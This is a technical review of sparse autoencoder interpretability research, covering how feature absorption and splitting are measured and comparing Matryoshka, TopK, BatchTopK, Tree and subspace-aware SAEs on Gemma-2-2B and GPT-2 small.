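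The choice of main latents can affect the absorption score just as much. A capital-L latent that raises F1 by 0.031 counts as a main latent, and tokens on which it fires alone score close to 0. At 0.029, the benchmark treats it as an absorbing latent, and the same tokens score close to 1. An SAE that splits every letter into several useful latents can also have little absorption, because they all count as main latents. An absorption score is therefore easier to interpret alongside the number of main latents per letter.

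The task also requires a language model that represents spelling clearly. In the measures that rely on labelled concepts, including absorption, Karvonen and colleagues saw substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M than on the much larger Gemma-2-2B. They attributed this to small models' weaker representations of concepts such as spelling, and based their main comparisons on Gemma-2-2B. A weak result on a small model could therefore reflect the model rather than the SAE.

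### Beyond first letters

Dalili and Mahdavi extended the test to ten concept families: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. A weekday latent that fails to fire on "Tuesday" is like an S latent that fails to fire on "short". They collected natural occurrences of each family's members from the Pile, a large text collection, whereas the SAEBench test set is a list of vocabulary tokens in which rare words count as much as common ones. The families are closer to the concepts that interpretability researchers care about, but ten is a small number, and a family with only four members, such as the seasons, has far fewer child features that could absorb the parent feature than a letter does.

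Their own design complicates the comparison because it replaces individual latents with groups of six decoder directions that switch on together. It uses groups because some concepts, such as the months, seem to occupy several dimensions of activation space. The family test counts a whole group as one unit but scores other SAEs latent by latent. This makes sense if researchers would interpret the group as a whole, and it makes the score independent of how the group arranges its six directions. However, a feature spread over six directions can then count as intact in their design and as absorption in a BatchTopK or Matryoshka SAE. Comparisons among the ordinary designs do not have this problem.

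The absorption in *HiPACE* is a different event, since there the parent replaces its children. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, $k$ children are active at once, and each adds a component of strength $\alpha$ to the shared direction. A single parent latent costs one sparsity penalty $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. Separate child latents cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. The parent latent is cheaper when

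$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With only one active child, no penalty is high enough. A token in the first-letter task is a single word, so the task measures a different event from the one in this model.

The family-level test applies this idea to real SAEs. Zhang and colleagues took families of nouns from WordNet, a database that records which nouns are kinds of others, and estimated a direction for each parent and child from the activations of Pythia-160M. For a family $F$ with $K$ children, they calculated

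$$\text{gap}(F) = s_{\text{parent}}(F) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{\text{child},j}(F)$$

where each $s$ measures how closely the SAE's decoder directions match the estimated direction. A family with a higher predicted threshold should favour child latents and have a smaller gap. After controlling for family size, the correlation between threshold and gap was −0.681 at layer 6 and −0.933 at layer 11. On new families, with the method fixed in advance, it was −0.605 and −0.914. Groups of unrelated nouns did not reproduce the pattern.

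That is decent evidence that decoder directions reflect noun families, at least in one small model. However, the preregistered measure had failed. It was the share of a family's members that had the same most active latent, and its correlation with the predicted threshold was +0.41, when the theory required a negative one. Zhang and colleagues traced the result to family size. In a family of $K$ members, the share is $1/K$ even if every member has its own latent, so small families score higher automatically. They developed the gap measure afterwards and estimated the parent direction differently at each of the two layers.

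None of this measures whether a general latent misses some of its cases. Zhang and colleagues make this distinction, and classify the reported reduction in absorption by Matryoshka SAEs as a result about missed cases. The size of the gap in their test would neither confirm nor contradict that result.

### Noise between runs

Two SAEs trained with the same settings but different random seeds can get different scores. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that this noise makes small improvements in SAE design hard to detect with SAEBench, and that training enough SAEs to average it out is often too expensive. Their examples are sparse probing and two measures of how well an SAE separates concepts, so they do not show how noisy the absorption score is. Karvonen and colleagues list absorption among the measures on which designs clearly differ, and report a 30–40% advantage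 for hierarchical designs on such measures.

Dalili and Mahdavi estimate the variation between seeds more directly, using three seeds per design on GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of mean first-letter absorption was 2.3 percentage points for BatchTopK SAEs. On the concept families, it was 1.4 points for BatchTopK, 3.6 for Matryoshka and 18.0 for TopK. Three seeds give only a rough idea of the spread, but a gap of two or three points between single SAEs could easily be due to chance, and the concept-family scores can vary much more.

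As an alternative, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a large artificial data set with 16,384 known features, 10,880 of them arranged in hierarchies. Because the true features are known, a researcher can measure each latent's precision and recall directly, without a probe or a rule for choosing main latents. With five seeds per setting, the spread was too small to see for most designs. However, the published averages cover all latents, so low recall could come from absorption or another failure. The data also contain only the kinds of structure the researchers built in.

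## Absorption results on language models

Bussmann and colleagues returned to the children's-story model, where the female-words latent of an ordinary SAE had missed "Lily" and "Sue", and trained a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents at the same average sparsity. It had a latent for female names without these gaps, as well as separate latents for Lily and Sue. The result matches the theory, but the researchers chose this concept because ordinary SAEs handle it badly, and one concept isn't enough to estimate how often nesting works. To measure that, they ran the first-letter task on Gemma-2-2B.

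### The main experiment on Gemma-2-2B

The SAEs in this experiment had 65,536 latents and learned from 500 million tokens of the Pile. They reconstructed the residual stream, the running activation vector that every layer reads and adds to, at layer 12 of the model's 26. Bussmann and colleagues trained five Matryoshka SAEs, with L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320, and compared them with six other designs:

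- ReLU SAEs, the oldest design, penalize the sum of the latent activations.
- P-annealing SAEs start from the same penalty and change it during training, so that it behaves more and more like a count of active latents.
- Gated and JumpReLU SAEs handle the question of whether a latent fires separately from the question of how strongly it fires. JumpReLU does this with a learned threshold for each latent.
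- TopK and BatchTopK SAEs cap the number of active latents, per token or per batch.

At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. The rule for choosing main latents did not cause this gap. The BatchTopK SAE had about three main latents per letter, while the Matryoshka SAE had one. Extra main latents can only lower the absorption rate, because the words they cover no longer count as absorbed.

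Bussmann and colleagues do not say which absorption measure they used for these figures. They describe cases in which a letter's latents fail to fire, which sounds like the 2024 rate or full absorption. But they ran SAEBench's evaluations, and Karvonen and colleagues define that benchmark's score as fractional absorption, so the figures are most likely averages of fractional scores. If so, the BatchTopK SAE did not necessarily miss half of the words. Its average would also be 0.49 if its main latents fired on every word but supplied only about half of the letter direction.

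The same reading limits how many words the Matryoshka SAE could have missed. Under SAEBench's loose settings, a word on which no main latent fires almost automatically scores 1, so the average can't fall below the share of such words. Since the average was 0.05, at least one main latent fired on about 95% or more of the words that the probe classified correctly. This is the result's most useful consequence for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector. The limit would not follow if the figures were 2024 rates, which count a missed word only when the ablation test identifies a single absorbing latent.

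The ceiling also limits how much of the gap could come from poorer reconstruction. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations and the BatchTopK SAE explained 72%. First-letter information is a small part of the total variance, so those two points could in principle include most of it. But if an SAE had lost the letter direction completely, its main latents wouldn't fire and its score would be near 1. The score could still miss a main latent that fires on nearly every S word but well below the right strength, with no other latent making up the difference.

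Chance overlaps with the letter direction may also make 0.05 close to the lowest score this test can give. The same overlaps affect the BatchTopK SAE, so they cannot explain the gap. Bussmann and colleagues report a single Matryoshka SAE run for each L0, but the gap of 0.44 is many times the variation between seeds that Dalili and Mahdavi measured on GPT-2 small.

### The SAEBench suite

Karvonen and colleagues compared the same designs over a wider range of settings. They trained SAEs of seven designs, the six above and the Matryoshka SAE, at three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target L0 values (20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640). They did this on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model. All combinations would make 252 SAEs, and they report more than 200. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same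 order.

Researchers set L0 directly in TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. In the other designs they choose a sparsity penalty and L0 follows from it, sometimes reaching 1,000 in this suite. Two designs therefore rarely have exactly the same L0. Because absorption depends strongly on L0, a fair comparison has to look at whole curves of absorption against L0.

On Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores and did best on five of the benchmark's eight measures. Their lead was clearest at L0 values from 40 to 200. Above 200, they often did not outperform the other designs, though this finding covers the whole benchmark, not absorption specifically. ReLU SAEs had the worst absorption scores. P-annealing SAEs consistently had less absorption than Gated SAEs, even though Gated SAEs preserved the language model's predictions better, so a design's reconstruction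 quality is a poor guide to its absorption.

Karvonen and colleagues give a 30–40% margin for hierarchical designs on both absorption and spurious-correlation removal, which tests how cleanly an SAE separates two concepts. Matryoshka is the only hierarchical design among the seven. The researchers do not say whether the margin is in percentage points or relative to the other designs' scores. Percentage points seem more likely, because the figures from Bussmann and colleagues at an L0 of 40, 0.05 and 0.49, differ by 44 points, or by 90% in relative terms. If so, their gap is somewhat larger than the typical one.

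The two papers are not independent evidence. They share two authors, Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda, and use the same six sets of baseline SAEs and the same metric. Their Matryoshka SAEs may also be the same trained networks, since both papers describe SAEs of the same size, trained on the same layer with the same amount of data. SAEBench extends the original result to more dictionary sizes, more L0 values and a second language model, but any quirk in the baselines or the absorption score would affect both papers in the same way.

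### Why the lead depends on L0

Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0, and the sparsity budget may explain this. In the BatchTopK simulation by Chanin and colleagues, absorption brought the average number of latents needed just below the limit of two. With a limit of three, a code without absorption would also have fit, so absorption would have had no advantage. A language model probably represents far more features per token than a typical SAE has active latents, so raising L0 weakens the incentive for absorption but doesn't remove it.

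However, a weaker incentive to absorb the parent remains. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the ordinary SAE absorbed the parent at every positive penalty $\lambda$ because the parent always had the same strength, so the child latent could carry it exactly. Suppose instead that the parent's strength varies around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3, on inputs that contain the child. A single latent has one activation value for both directions, so it can't follow this variation, and its lowest possible average squared error is about 0.04. A separate parent latent removes that error but adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so absorbing the parent gives the ordinary SAE a lower loss only when $\lambda$ is above about 0.04.

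In a Matryoshka SAE whose inner dictionary contains only the parent latent, the same hole also costs the inner reconstruction the parent's whole squared strength, which averages 1.09. The threshold then rises to about 1.13. Raising L0 has the same effect as lowering $\lambda$:

| Penalty per active latent | Ordinary SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.13 (very low L0) | absorbs the parent | absorbs the parent |
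| Between 0.04 and 1.13 | absorbs the parent | keeps the parent latent on |
| Below 0.04 (high L0) | keeps the parent latent on | keeps the parent latent on |

Real features differ in strength and variability, so a real SAE would move gradually from one row to the next. The example still accounts for two findings: absorption falls as L0 rises in every design, and the Matryoshka SAE has its largest advantage at moderate L0, where ordinary SAEs absorb most of the features that nesting can protect.

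High L0 may also harm Matryoshka SAEs directly, because so many of the active latents are early ones. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) measured this on GPT-2 small, using Matryoshka SAEs with 24,576 latents and four prefixes. The first 1,536 latents accounted for about 21 of the 32 active latents at the lowest L0 and 56 of the 80 at the highest, or 65% and 70%. If the first 2,048 latents of the Gemma-2-2B design also made up two-thirds of the active latents, about 213 of them would be active on an average token at an L0 of 320, and each would fire on roughly one token in ten. Few properties that a person would recognise are that common, so at this density the inner dictionary probably can't have a separate latent for each general feature.

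Bussmann and colleagues saw a similar decline on a chess-playing model with 512-dimensional activations, though on measures other than absorption. Their Matryoshka SAEs matched the other designs at low L0 but fell somewhat behind at L0 above about 150. They suggested that 150 active latents are already a large fraction of what such a small space can represent. The same reasoning would apply to the small language models used in other tests.

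### Pythia-160M

The results on Pythia-160M do not confirm the lead on Gemma-2-2B. On the smaller model, hierarchical designs lose their advantage on spurious-correlation removal, and Karvonen and colleagues do not say which design leads on absorption. They attribute the difference to the smaller model's weaker representations, as with the other measures based on labelled concepts.

That is plausible for first letters. If the probe's direction is a poor estimate, or the model has no clear letter feature, there is little absorption for nesting to prevent. But it also means the strongest evidence for nesting comes from one layer of one language model. Tests on GPT-2 small, which is about the size of Pythia-160M, are therefore more informative than its age would suggest, especially since independent research groups ran them.

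### Support from GPT-2 small

Cao and colleagues compared TopK SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs, their own Tree SAEs, and Matching Pursuit SAEs (a 2025 design by Valérie Costa and colleagues) on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Each SAE had 24,576 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens of the Pile. The first three designs had an L0 of 32, 48, 64 or 80, while Matching Pursuit SAEs had only a maximum number of active latents. The Matryoshka SAEs used the TopK rule instead of BatchTopK and had either two or four prefixes. Both versions had less absorption than the TopK SAE throughout this L0 range.

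Cao and colleagues plot the scores without tabulating them, so the size of the gap is harder to determine than its direction. Their result is still the best independent support for the original claim, because nesting helped even though the language model, layer, sparsity rule and prefix sizes all differed from those in the Gemma-2-2B experiment. They used only two prefixes, the first of which held a quarter of the latents.

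Much like a Matryoshka SAE, the Tree SAE has several levels of latents, and each level has to improve the reconstruction from the levels before it. The Tree SAE also assigns a parent to each latent below the first level, and the latent may fire only when its parent fires. Every few thousand training steps, the procedure moves latents that have stopped firing to parents where they might be more useful. The parent rule prevents a child latent from firing when its own parent doesn't, but it does not rule out absorption in general. A latent for "short" can still absorb the "starts with S" direction if it has a different parent or no parent. Even if the "starts with S" latent is its parent, that parent could fire at a fraction of its proper strength, which a fractional score would count as partial absorption.

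The extra rule made little difference at the main dictionary size of 24,576 latents, where Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had about the same absorption for L0 values from 32 to 80. The Tree SAE had less absorption at 6,144 latents and an L0 of 8, but the two were again about equal at 49,152 latents and an L0 of 64. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the strict hierarchy also leaves more latents unused.

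Matching Pursuit SAEs did much worse, although they were also designed to learn hierarchies. They choose latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left unexplained. On artificial data with correlated features, they had recovered a hierarchy that Matryoshka SAEs could not fully reconstruct. On GPT-2 small, they gave the best reconstruction of the four designs but clearly more absorption than plain TopK. Success on artificial hierarchies did not carry over to a language model in this case, which is a reason for caution about the toy experiments with Matryoshka SAEs too.

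Cao and colleagues also describe a failure that absorption scores don't detect. In one of their Matryoshka SAEs, with an L0 of 80, a general latent fired on more than 98% of the tokens where either of two narrower latents fired. Only one of the narrower latents had a related meaning, though the overlap alone would suggest that both were special cases of the general latent. The researchers checked this by training a probe on each narrow latent's tokens and comparing its direction with the general latent's decoder direction. The general latent fired only weakly on the unrelated latent's tokens. Absorption scores penalize general latents for firing too rarely but not for firing too widely, so an SAE could improve its score by having general latents fire on almost everything.

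### Contrary results on GPT-2 small

Dalili and Mahdavi reached a different conclusion on layer 7 of the same model. They trained TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, along with their own subspace-aware SAE, on 300 million tokens of web text. The subspace-aware SAE groups decoder directions in sixes. They trained each design with three random seeds at L0 values of 60, 120 and 240. The table gives average absorption in per cent for dictionaries with 24,576 decoder directions, and lower is better.

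| Measure | L0 | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Subspace-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letters, mean | 60 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 17.9 | 10.7 |
| | 120 | 21.7 | 25.3 | 37.5 | 11.3 |
| | 240 | 23.1 | 32.4 | 52.1 | 21.5 |
| First letters, full | 60 | 22.0 | 14.8 | 19.3 | 16.3 |
| | 120 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 35.0 | 8.7 |
| | 240 | 17.8 | 28.1 | 46.6 | 7.8 |
| Concept families, mean | 60 | 49.2 | 48.8 | 32.0 | 5.5 |
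| | 120 | 52.7 | 55.2 | 46.4 | 23.9 |
| | 240 | 54.3 | 65.9 | 59.4 | 45.7 |

On the first-letter task, the Matryoshka SAE had the highest mean absorption at every L0. Its absorption was 16 points higher than TopK's at an L0 of 120 and 29 points higher at 240, while results varied by less than 4 points between seeds. It also had higher absorption than TopK in dictionaries half and twice as large. It had higher absorption than BatchTopK in six of the nine combinations of dictionary size and L0, and one of the other three was nearly a tie.

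At an L0 of 60, the disagreement with Cao and colleagues may come from how absorption is measured. Mean absorption in this study counts at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1 with the probe, which together must supply 40% of the letter direction. Full absorption counts a single latent with a cosine as low as 0.025 if it supplies 40% by itself and all the main latents are inactive. If both measures used the same cosine threshold, full absorption could not exceed mean absorption, because a fully absorbed word would score 1 on both. But for the TopK SAE, full absorption is 22.0% and mean absorption is 11.6%. So on at least a tenth of the test words, the letter was absorbed by a latent with a cosine between 0.025 and 0.1, which mean absorption does not count.

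This range is plausible for an absorbing latent, since the "short" latent in Gemma-2-2B had a cosine of only 0.12. The two measures differ by little more than a point for the Matryoshka SAE at this L0, so the mean measure undercounts absorption much more in the TopK SAE than in the Matryoshka SAE. On full absorption at an L0 of 60, the Matryoshka SAE did better than TopK at all three dictionary sizes, by 1 point at the smallest and almost 8 at the largest. This agrees with the results of Cao and colleagues, who tested L0 values up to 80.

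The results at L0s of 120 and 240 are harder to reconcile, since Matryoshka SAEs were clearly worse than TopK on both measures. One possible reason is the number of active latents relative to the number of dimensions. GPT-2 small has 768-dimensional activations, so an L0 of 80 is about 10% of the dimensions and 120 is about 16%. On Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2,300 dimensions, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs were often not superior above an L0 of 200, or about 9%. These figures would fit a rule that nesting stops helping when the active latents exceed roughly a tenth of the dimensions, but they come from different measures, and none of the studies was designed to test such a rule.

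Dalili and Mahdavi found that mean absorption rose with L0 for all three conventional designs, whereas Karvonen and colleagues saw it fall, as the budget argument predicts. The SAEBench suite includes L0 values above a quarter of Gemma-2-2B's number of dimensions, so having many active latents relative to dimensions doesn't seem enough to reverse the trend. Training length is also an unlikely cause. When Karvonen and colleagues tested checkpoints of TopK and ReLU SAEs, many measures had reached most of their final value after 50 million tokens, and the GPT-2 SAEs were trained on six times as many.

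A better candidate is that Dalili and Mahdavi did not normalize the inputs to their conventional SAEs. BatchTopK ranks activations across tokens, so tokens with unusually long activation vectors can take a disproportionate share of the active latents, while TopK gives every token the same number. The published Matryoshka design uses BatchTopK, whereas Cao and colleagues combined nesting with TopK. This explanation is consistent with the steep rise in mean absorption for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at higher L0, but only a rerun with normalized inputs or a different sparsity rule could confirm it. Until then, the evidence does not justify assuming that a Matryoshka SAE trained on a small model at an L0 above 100 will have less absorption than a plain TopK SAE.

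### Concept families and designs that beat nesting

The same Matryoshka SAEs did better on the ten concept families, such as weekdays, countries and colours. Their mean absorption was lower than that of both TopK and BatchTopK, by 17 points at an L0 of 60 and by 6 to 9 points at 120. At 240 it was lower than BatchTopK's but higher than TopK's. Results varied widely between seeds, by up to 18 points for TopK at an L0 of 120, so the advantage at 60 is more convincing than the one at 120.

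This is the opposite of what the frequency argument would suggest, since first letters are the more common features. A possible explanation is that nesting protects a parent feature only if it contributes enough to the reconstruction to be included in an inner dictionary. GPT-2 small may represent a word's first letter only faintly, while "weekday" or "country" may be a strong feature on the few tokens where it occurs. A simple test would be to check whether the main latents for letters are in the first prefix or a later one. If they are in a later one, the poor scores on letters would reflect features that nesting could not protect.

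In this experiment, plain TopK SAEs had less absorption than the Matryoshka SAE on the first-letter test, and of the newer designs, the subspace-aware SAE improved on it most clearly. Its mean absorption was 26 points lower than the Matryoshka SAE's at an L0 of 120 and 31 points lower at 240, and it was also lower at both values in the smaller and larger dictionaries. At an L0 of 60, it was lower only in the middle-sized dictionary and about the same in the other two. Dalili and Mahdavi scored the subspace-aware SAE's coordinates individually, like the other designs' latents, so the comparison does not depend on treating a group of six directions as one unit. The subspace-aware SAE reconstructed somewhat worse, reaching 98.7% at an L0 of 120 against 99.6% for the Matryoshka SAE, on a scale where 100% means that the language model predicts text as well as with its original activations.

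It is less certain that the groups caused the lower absorption, because the subspace-aware SAE also had normalized inputs and a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training, which the conventional SAEs lacked. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups from six directions to two, mean absorption on first letters rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%, still far below the Matryoshka SAE's 37.5%. Wide groups are therefore probably not the main reason for the low score on letters. On the concept families, the same change raised absorption from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the Matryoshka SAE's 46.4%. Most of the advantage on families therefore depends on wide groups, which that test scores as single units.

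## Feature splitting as dictionaries grow

An absorption test scores the general latent that remains, but splitting leaves no general latent to score, so researchers have measured splitting in three indirect ways. They count the latents a classifier needs to recognise a given first letter, look in a larger dictionary for the counterpart of a general latent from a small one, or measure how much the decoder directions in a dictionary overlap. Nested SAEs have done better than ordinary ones on all three measures, but none of them shows by itself whether a finer latent is a fault. That depends on what the finer latent adds and what happens to the general one.

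### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, added latents from a larger ordinary SAE to a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. If adding a latent lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE now represents the same information twice, and they call the latent a reconstruction latent. A reconstruction latent can replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

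Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so they classified each latent in the larger SAE by the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the smaller SAE. On GPT-2 small, latents below 0.7 counted as novel and the rest as reconstruction latents. For two SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the threshold was 0.4. On GPT-2 small, they went from 768 to 12,288 latents in four doublings. At each step, adding the novel latents raised L0 and lowered the error. Swapping in the reconstruction latents then lowered L0 on average, and usually lowered the error as well. Larger SAEs therefore represent things that smaller ones miss, but they also give a sparser representation of what the smaller ones already captured.

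In Bussmann and colleagues' summary, only a third of the larger SAE's latents represent novel concepts when an SAE doubles in size. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites the same research to argue that many latents in a growing dictionary are only more selective versions of existing ones. If an SAE grows from 1,000 to 2,000 latents, about 667 are novel and 1,333 replace the original 1,000. Splitting therefore uses only about a third of the added capacity, assuming that nearly every old latent has a counterpart in the larger SAE.

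The line between novel and reconstruction latents is also blurry. Suppose a "Lily" latent has absorbed the "female" direction, so its decoder direction has a "female" part and a "Lily" part that are perpendicular and equally strong. Its cosine with the smaller SAE's female-names latent is 0.71, so on GPT-2 small it barely counts as a reconstruction latent, even though it separates Lily from other names, which the smaller SAE could not do. If the "Lily" part were slightly stronger, the latent would count as novel, although it would still have absorbed the general feature.

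Some finer latents are useful. Leask and colleagues cite an SAE latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters) that became three latents in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded text. They also cite a large SAE with latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent, which would help a researcher tracing how a model handles chemistry. A finer latent is an improvement if it adds a real distinction and the general latent keeps firing alongside it, but it is a problem if the general latent disappears or the finer latents do not correspond to any distinction in the model.

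Shi and colleagues describe a case of the latter kind in GPT-2 small. The task is to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model tracks a position attribute with only two values. An SAE spread this attribute over at least ten latents, each firing on a small set of prompts with no evident common meaning and little overlap with the other sets. Activations alone don't show whether such latents play distinct roles, so Shi and colleagues suggest a causal test. The training loss doesn't discourage this outcome. On one distribution they discuss, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two.

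In stitching terms, an ordinary SAE can grow by adding novel latents or by replacing old latents with narrower ones. A nested SAE's inner reconstructions get worse if it replaces a general latent, so its later latents should be useful mainly for what they add. Leask and colleagues tested only ordinary SAEs, so nobody has confirmed this by stitching the prefixes of a nested one.

### Latents per letter

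The simplest evidence comes from the first-letter task. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B had about one main latent per letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE.

A latent counts only if it raises the classifier's F1 score by 0.03, and how many more words it must catch to do that depends on how good the classifier already is. If the existing latents never fire on wrong words and catch 90% of the right ones, a new latent must catch about another 5.5% of the right ones. If they catch half, another 3.5% is enough. A latent for a single word rarely reaches either figure, so the count mostly reflects splits into a few large pieces. Some of these splits may be harmless. Separate latents for capital and lowercase letters, like the "L" and "l" pair that Chanin and colleagues found, would explain one of the BatchTopK SAE's two extra latents per letter.

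The rule fails when a letter breaks into very small pieces. Suppose an SAE has no "starts with S" latent, only a separate latent for each of 1,000 S words. The best single latent catches 0.1% of the words, the next adds another 0.1%, and the F1 score rises by about 0.002. The rule stops there and counts one latent for the letter, as it would for a perfect SAE. The absorption score distinguishes the two cases, because the main latent in the split SAE would not fire on almost any S word and the score would be near 1. The Matryoshka SAE had an absorption score of 0.05, so its single latent per letter appears to be general.

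Cao and colleagues found the same advantage on GPT-2 small. Their Matryoshka SAEs split letters less than TopK SAEs at every L0 they tried, with either number of prefixes. Matching Pursuit SAEs did worse than TopK on this measure too.

### Following a general latent across sizes

The letter test is a poor way to tell whether a larger dictionary keeps a smaller one's general latents, because it doesn't involve the smaller dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes on the children's-story model, where the female-words latent no longer covered "Lily" and "Sue" once the dictionary reached 1,000 latents. Their reference SAEs, ordinary SAEs with 30 to 10,000 latents, were trained on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. They then linked latents between SAEs of neighbouring sizes to form trees.

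The links depend on when latents fire, not on their decoder directions. For a latent $A$ in one SAE and a latent $B$ in the next larger one, the score is

$$s(A \to B) = \frac{\sum_{x} f_A(x)\,f_B(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{x} f_A(x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{x} f_B(x)^2}} \cdot \frac{\max f_B}{\max f_A}$$

where the sums cover only the tokens $x$ on which $B$ fires. Leaving out the other tokens means that a general latent loses nothing for firing on cases outside $B$. The second factor should reduce the score of latents that barely fire. A pair with a score above 0.6 becomes parent and child in the tree, and if $B$ has several possible parents, the tree shows only the one with the highest score.

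This score finds related latents well but is poor at detecting tokens where a latent should fire and doesn't. When $B$ is the 1,000-latent SAE's version of the female-words latent, it doesn't fire on most "Lily" and "Sue" tokens, so those tokens drop out of the sums and the match still looks close. A person has to compare the activations to see what is missing. Bussmann and colleagues therefore present the trees as a way to find likely cases of absorption, not as a full map of the model's concepts. The trees do not show how many general latents disappear as a dictionary grows.

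Links based on firing can also mislead because a general latent may fire weakly on an unrelated latent's tokens, as Cao and colleagues found in a Matryoshka SAE. In another of their SAEs, this made a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" look like the child of one for times, such as "today" and "morning". In a third, a latent with no evident meaning fired on about 20% of tokens and so appeared to be the parent of most narrow latents. They compared four versions of the score, checking each proposed pair against a probe trained on the child's tokens. A version that scales by maximum activation, as Bussmann and colleagues did, found the fewest genuine pairs at every sparsity level, and one that only records whether each latent fires found the most. These tests looked for pairs within a single Tree SAE, so they do not give an error rate for links between SAEs of different sizes. The female-words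 example doesn't depend on the score, since anyone can check that Lily and Sue are female names.

The 2024 experiments on the same model used a stricter measure to match latents, the correlation between their activations over all tokens, which falls when one latent fails to fire where the other does. The 300-latent SAE's female-words latent had a correlation of 0.98 with its closest match in a 25,000-latent Matryoshka SAE. If both latents fired rarely and always at one strength, and one missed 4% of the cases where the other fired, their correlation would be about 0.98, so the match could have missed a few cases but not a common name. In the ordinary SAE of the same size and L0, the closest match to the female-words latent was the latent for variants of "she".

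Repeating this for every latent in the smaller reference SAEs gives a broader test. On average, the Matryoshka SAEs matched these latents better than ordinary SAEs did at most places in the model. The exceptions were the input to the first layer and the output of the first attention block, where the model has done little processing beyond identifying the token. This broader test is the best evidence that the female-words case is typical. However, a close match shows only that the large SAE resembles a small one, and a small SAE's latents may mix several features.

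### Latents that share a direction

When narrow latents replace a general one, their decoder directions still include the general direction, so overlap between decoder directions can reveal splitting without a labelled concept. For example, ten punctuation latents might each point along the sum of a shared "punctuation" direction and a direction of their own, with all eleven directions perpendicular and equal in length. Any two of these latents then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If a general punctuation latent supplies the shared direction instead, the ten latents need only their own directions, and the cosine similarity between any two of them falls to zero.

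Bussmann and colleagues took each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent and averaged these values over the dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B, the average was substantially lower for Matryoshka SAEs than for the six other designs. They interpret this as less feature composition, but the measure cannot distinguish composition from splitting or absorption. "Red triangle" and "red square" have the same cosine of 0.5 as the punctuation latents, and a "Lily" latent that has absorbed "female" similarly overlaps with the female-names latent. Some overlap may also come from the language model. If its directions for Monday and Tuesday are similar, accurate latents for them will be similar too.

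Chance alone would make this average rise only slightly with dictionary size. In Gemma-2-2B's activation space, the closest neighbour of a random direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.08 among 4,096 random directions and about 0.09 among 65,536. On GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues also found much less overlap between latents in Matryoshka SAEs than in TopK SAEs, and even more in Matching Pursuit SAEs than in TopK SAEs. Their Tree SAEs had slightly more overlap than the Matryoshka SAEs.

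A second SAE trained on the first one's decoder directions can find parts that a direction shares with several others, even when it isn't close to any of them. Leask and colleagues call this second SAE a meta-SAE, and they found that its latents resemble those of smaller ordinary SAEs. The parts that a large SAE's latents share are therefore often the general concepts of a smaller dictionary.

Bussmann and colleagues trained such second SAEs with a quarter as many latents as the SAE under study and an average of four active latents per decoder direction. For SAEs with 36,864 latents, the second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK decoder directions and 42% in the Matryoshka ones. Even with no shared structure, it could explain about 25% by copying a quarter of the directions. Above that baseline, shared structure accounts for 30 points in the BatchTopK SAE and 17 in the Matryoshka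 SAE. Nesting thus removes a large part of the overlap but leaves a good deal, which may include both real similarity between the model's features and splits that nesting didn't prevent.

The gap widened as the dictionaries grew, because the second SAE explained a growing share of the BatchTopK directions but a roughly constant share of the Matryoshka directions. However, the Matryoshka sizes in this experiment appear to be the five prefixes of a single trained SAE, whereas Bussmann and colleagues trained a separate BatchTopK SAE for each size. If so, the Matryoshka results show how overlap changes from the inner to the outer latents of one nested SAE, which may differ from the effect of training a larger one.

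### From 4,000 to a million latents

Karvonen et al. and Bussmann et al. both compared SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In SAEBench, Karvonen et al. found that absorption got worse with size for every design, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Bussmann et al. describe Matryoshka SAEs as improving or stable with size on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse. These accounts are compatible, because a slight rise in absorption can look stable next to much larger changes in other designs. The evidence supports the weaker claim that nesting slows the growth of absorption but doesn't stop it.

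Reconstruction improved with dictionary size for all designs, and so did automated interpretability scores, in which a language model judges how well a description predicts when a latent fires. Someone who checked only these two measures would choose the largest dictionary available and would not see the general latents deteriorate.

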